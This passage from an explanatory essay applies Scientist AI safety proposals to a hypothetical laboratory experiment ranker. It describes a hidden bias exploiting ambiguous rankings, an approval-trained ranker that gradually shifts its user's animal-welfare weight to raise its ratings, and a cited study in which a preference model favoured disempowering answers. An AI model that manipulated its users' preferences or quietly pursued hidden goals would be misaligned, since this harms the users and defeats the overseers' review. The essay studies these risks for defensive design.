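#### One correct probability for each question

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues identify one case where a question can have more than one valid answer, which would give a hidden agent room to choose. The probability of a statement given a condition is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of the condition. If the condition is impossible, this is 0 divided by 0, and any answer satisfies the training objective. For example, the scaffold might ask what the head would do if they gave animals no weight and also refused the study for the animals' sake. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely.

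In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to be zero for the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data, and positive for every other set of answers.

An unsettled preference seems to break this condition, since the head may find every weight from 0.05 to 0.12 reasonable. Whether it does depends on what the scaffold asks:

- *"The head's weight is above 0.08."* If the head has no view, this falls outside the 2026 paper's accuracy guarantees, which cover only claims with a definite truth value. The paper treats "Red is the best color" as invalid and replaces it with a statement about who prefers red. That replacement doesn't help here, because it assumes that the person has a preference. The Predictor could still return a number, and the prior and the data might even determine it uniquely, but it wouldn't be an estimate of anything.
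- *"The head would choose the assay on Monday, after visiting the animal house."* This has a definite answer, and so does the same question about a Monday spent meeting patients. The correct probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.3. Each is unique, but they favour different experiments.
- *"Which experiment should rank first?"* At some of the reasonable weights it is the study, and at others the assay, so both orders are acceptable.

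When a preference is unsettled, the condition therefore still holds for well-posed questions to the Predictor but fails for the ranking. If a laboratory makes 20 such decisions a year, each with two acceptable orders, the ranker has more than a million acceptable combinations of answers. A hidden bias towards cell assays could settle all 20 in their favour without making a mistake, a result that fair coin flips would produce about once in a million years. The ranker loses this freedom if it follows a rule fixed in advance, such as minimizing the greatest regret, or if it prints the threshold and leaves the order open.

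#### Training that never rewards the effects of an answer

Bengio and colleagues call training *consequence-invariant* if it never rewards or penalizes a Predictor for the real, predicted or desired consequences of using its answers. This condition applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the system and the rule for choosing between saved versions. In the laboratory, developers could train the Predictor on records of which earlier compounds worked, but they couldn't select the version whose users reported the best results. If the Predictor's answers later affect the world, developers can add the results to the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

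The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers. It may estimate that the head will run whichever experiment ranks first, as long as training never rewarded it for getting the head to run any of them.

The formal definition uses symmetry. For example, a number might move up or down by one at each step, with the Predictor's published forecast affecting which way it goes. If swapping "up" and "down" makes no difference to the prior, it should make no difference to a consequence-invariant Predictor either. Any pull towards +5 on one side must come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other, so the Predictor can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The laboratory's two experiments differ in cost, reliability and much else, so no obvious symmetry swaps them, and this property might not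 exclude a bias towards one of them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the requirement is hard to verify by observing a system's answers.

Gap-filling can bring back the incentive that this training is meant to remove. If the scaffold asks an ordinary chat model how much weight to give the animals, the ranking depends on a model whose developers probably trained it on people's reactions. That model isn't disinterested, even if the Predictor is.

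#### A scaffold with audited criteria

The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to consider consequences but requires it to make every choice by explicit criteria that people have audited, such as how well the answers fit fixed data or which option has the lower estimated risk of harm. A utility function that lists 0.1 points per animal could meet this standard if someone has checked and accepted it. A language model that picks a winner after a debate would have difficulty meeting it, because the criterion isn't written down.

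The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. It compares the risk of a specified harm if it releases an answer with the risk if it withholds the answer, and withholds it if releasing it would increase the risk too much. Designers have to specify the harm, and they can leave something out here too. If their definition doesn't mention animals, the guardrail won't protect animals. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harm to people, and remark that a definition that could withstand heavy optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

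The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may not be true in the laboratory. Without a ranking, the head might develop the compound straight away, which is worth only 4 points and has a 60% chance of failing.

### The 2026 safety bound

Even with the right training objective, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

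```
P(training yields a dangerous Predictor)  ≤  C × R
```

A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. All possible Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million at every stage of training.

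The proof is short. C × R limits the dangerous fraction in each band, so it also limits the average over all the bands. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The argument for a small C is that nothing in consequence-invariant training points towards the dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by coincidence. This also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral.

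Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that R is large by finding dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small. The bound also defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the same data, so it can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

The theorem's safety bound covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or the safety of agentic scaffolds built around a Predictor. An experiment ranker needs a scaffold to apply the utility function, so the theorem doesn't show that the whole ranker is safe, even if the scaffold never acts.

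It also has little bearing on a badly filled gap. If the weight is either 0 or 0.2, a ranker that averages the two by probability puts the study first when the probability of 0.2 is below 40%. One small error, such as estimating that probability at 41% instead of 39%, reverses the order, so the ranking can be wrong without 10,000 coordinated errors.

### Whether mistakes stay small

A wrong weight usually does limited damage in a single laboratory. If the laboratory confuses weights of 0 and 0.2, it loses 4.8 points by wrongly running the study or 3.2 by wrongly running the assay. Both losses are small because the weights lie close to the threshold. If the head's true weight were 1 point per animal, a literal ranker's mistake would lose 36.8 points, more than the value of a perfect test.

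A default that many laboratories share is a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 laboratories use the same ranker, and half of their heads hold one of the two weights while half hold the other. With a default of 0, every laboratory runs the study. The 500 heads who mind about animals lose 2,400 points in total, and their laboratories use 20,000 animals. With a default of 0.1, every laboratory runs the assay, and the other 500 heads lose 1,600 points in total. The second default does less damage, but the errors don't cancel out under either default. Asking each head would avoid both losses, if the heads know their own weights and the questions don't take too much time.

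The claim that mistakes stay small is strongest when the plausible weights cover a narrow range, different laboratories supply their own weights, and someone compares the results with what the laboratory heads wanted. It is weakest when an error changes the evidence people would use to detect it.

### A ranker trained on approval and used repeatedly

The risk rises most when developers train the ranker on how much people like its rankings, then let the same people use it for months. Approval is a reaction to the ranking, so this training rewards the ranker for its effect on people. Bengio and colleagues (2026) criticize training on human feedback for the same reason.

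People may approve of things that reduce their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, which scores answers so that developers can train an assistant to give the ones people prefer. The researchers prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate answers that could disempower users, then selected the one with the highest score. Although the preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored a disempowering answer highest when a better one was available. The researchers suggest that people may prefer disempowering answers in the short term. Because the prompt encouraged bad answers, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

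#### When approval changes the weight

Suppose the head starts with a weight of 0.1 and faces the same choice every month. Each study makes them more used to animal work and reduces the weight by a fifth, while an assay leaves it unchanged. They run whatever ranks first, then rate the ranking by its net value, using the weight they held when they chose.

| Month | Weight if the study always ranks first | Rating for the study | Rating for the assay |
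|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 13.4 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Total | | 77.6 | 73.2 |

A ranker that earns the highest total rating over six months will put the study first from the start. Six studies use 240 animals and, at the head's original weight, are worth 68.4 points, 4.8 fewer than six assays. By the third month the head agrees with the ranking, so asking them whether it reflects their values would not reveal a problem.

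Developers could get this result by testing several versions of the program and keeping the one with the best six-month ratings, even if the program contains no plan to change anyone's mind. With ratings from only the first three months, the assay would still score slightly higher. The longer the period over which training adds up approval, the more the program can raise the total by changing the person who gives it.

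*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which long interaction with a system makes the system's own objectives part of what its users want. The ranker's only objective here is approval, but the effect is similar, because the rankings produced the head's new weight even though it looks like an ordinary preference.

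#### When the ranker learns from choices it influenced

A related problem can arise without approval training, even if the head's values never change. Suppose the ranker starts with equal probabilities for weights of 0 and 0.2 and learns from what the head runs. As in the earlier example of inference from a stated utility, it assumes that a head with a weight of 0 would choose the study 83% of the time and a head with a weight of 0.2 only 8%.

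If the ranker puts the study first and a busy head runs it, the probability of the larger weight falls from 50% to 9%. If it puts the assay first and the head runs that, the probability rises to about 85%. Either way, the ranker becomes much more confident in a weight that supports its own recommendation, although the head's choice gave it no information about the weight.

Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which removes one route to this problem. But the 2025 proposal notes that feeding a system's outputs and new observations back into its next question could turn it into an agent. A scaffold that saves the head's choices and supplies them the following month does part of this. The scaffold should at least record which experiment ranked first each time, so that the Predictor can treat the head's choice of a top-ranked study as only weak evidence.

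#### Limiting the influence

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences. It compares how preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a human tutor in education. In the laboratory, the baseline might be a printed threshold that leaves the decision to the head. Suppose the head's weight would stay at 0.1 under that baseline, and the limit allows a change of 0.02. One study would lower the weight to 0.08, and a second would exceed the limit. Running one study and then five assays earns 72.4 points, less than the 73.2 for six assays, so the ranker would no longer gain by starting with a study.

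If the head's preference is unsettled, there may be no initial weight to measure a change from. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing probabilities of actions instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, ranges from 0 bits when they are identical to 1 bit when they don't overlap. If the head would have chosen the study in half of the situations they might face, and now would in 90% of them, the divergence is about 0.15 bits.

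A limit like this could also restrict a legitimate change of mind. The head may learn from the first study that the animals suffered less than expected, and so give their suffering less weight. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that preferences naturally change and focuses mainly on large or rapid shifts that the system causes, especially if people end up worse off. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and the same drift would look normal if the baseline were an enthusiastic colleague who recommended animal studies every month.

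A simpler precaution is for developers to leave approval out of the training. The laboratory can also write down the head's weight before the first ranking and ask someone who hasn't been using the ranker to review any change. The reviewer has to look at the whole series of monthly rankings, because each one may look acceptable by itself.

### What a reviewer should demand

The checks on a built ranker show how it behaves, but a reviewer also needs a record of the particular ranking under review. It should list every filled gap, the value the ranker used, where the value came from, the threshold at which the ranking changes, and who approved it. For a ranking that puts the assay first, it might look like this:

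| Gap | Value used | Source | Threshold | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per animal | 0.1 points | Language model, with no evidence about this head | Study ranks first below 0.08 | Nobody |
| Delay | 1 point per month | Programmer's estimate | Study ranks first below 0.8 | Head of the laboratory |
| Meaning of "works" | Tumours shrink | Programmer's reading of the request | Run neither if fewer than about 68% of the compounds that shrink tumours also lengthen life | Head of the laboratory |

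The ranker has to calculate each threshold with the other values in place. With animals at 0, the study leads until the delay penalty reaches 1.8 points per month, but with animals at 0.1, it leads only if the penalty is below 0.8.

The source should be specific enough to check. "Inferred from past decisions" isn't sufficient if the ranker influenced those decisions. If the preference is unsettled, the record should show that someone chose the weight, so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding about what the head wanted. The record should also list any experiments that a filter removed and the rule used to choose an order when more than one was acceptable.

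Approval needs to come from someone with the authority to give it. The head can decide the laboratory's goals, but an ethics committee may have to decide whether the animal study is permissible. In 2011, Karnofsky similarly told Tallinn that he thought a powerful tool would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one willing to accept checks from other people.

No record can list a gap that everyone has missed, so the reviewer should ask someone outside the project to look for effects that the utility leaves out. The reviewer can already see from this record that nobody has approved the weight given to the animals, although it decides the order of the experiments and is close to its threshold. The ranking should go back to the head before the laboratory runs any experiments.
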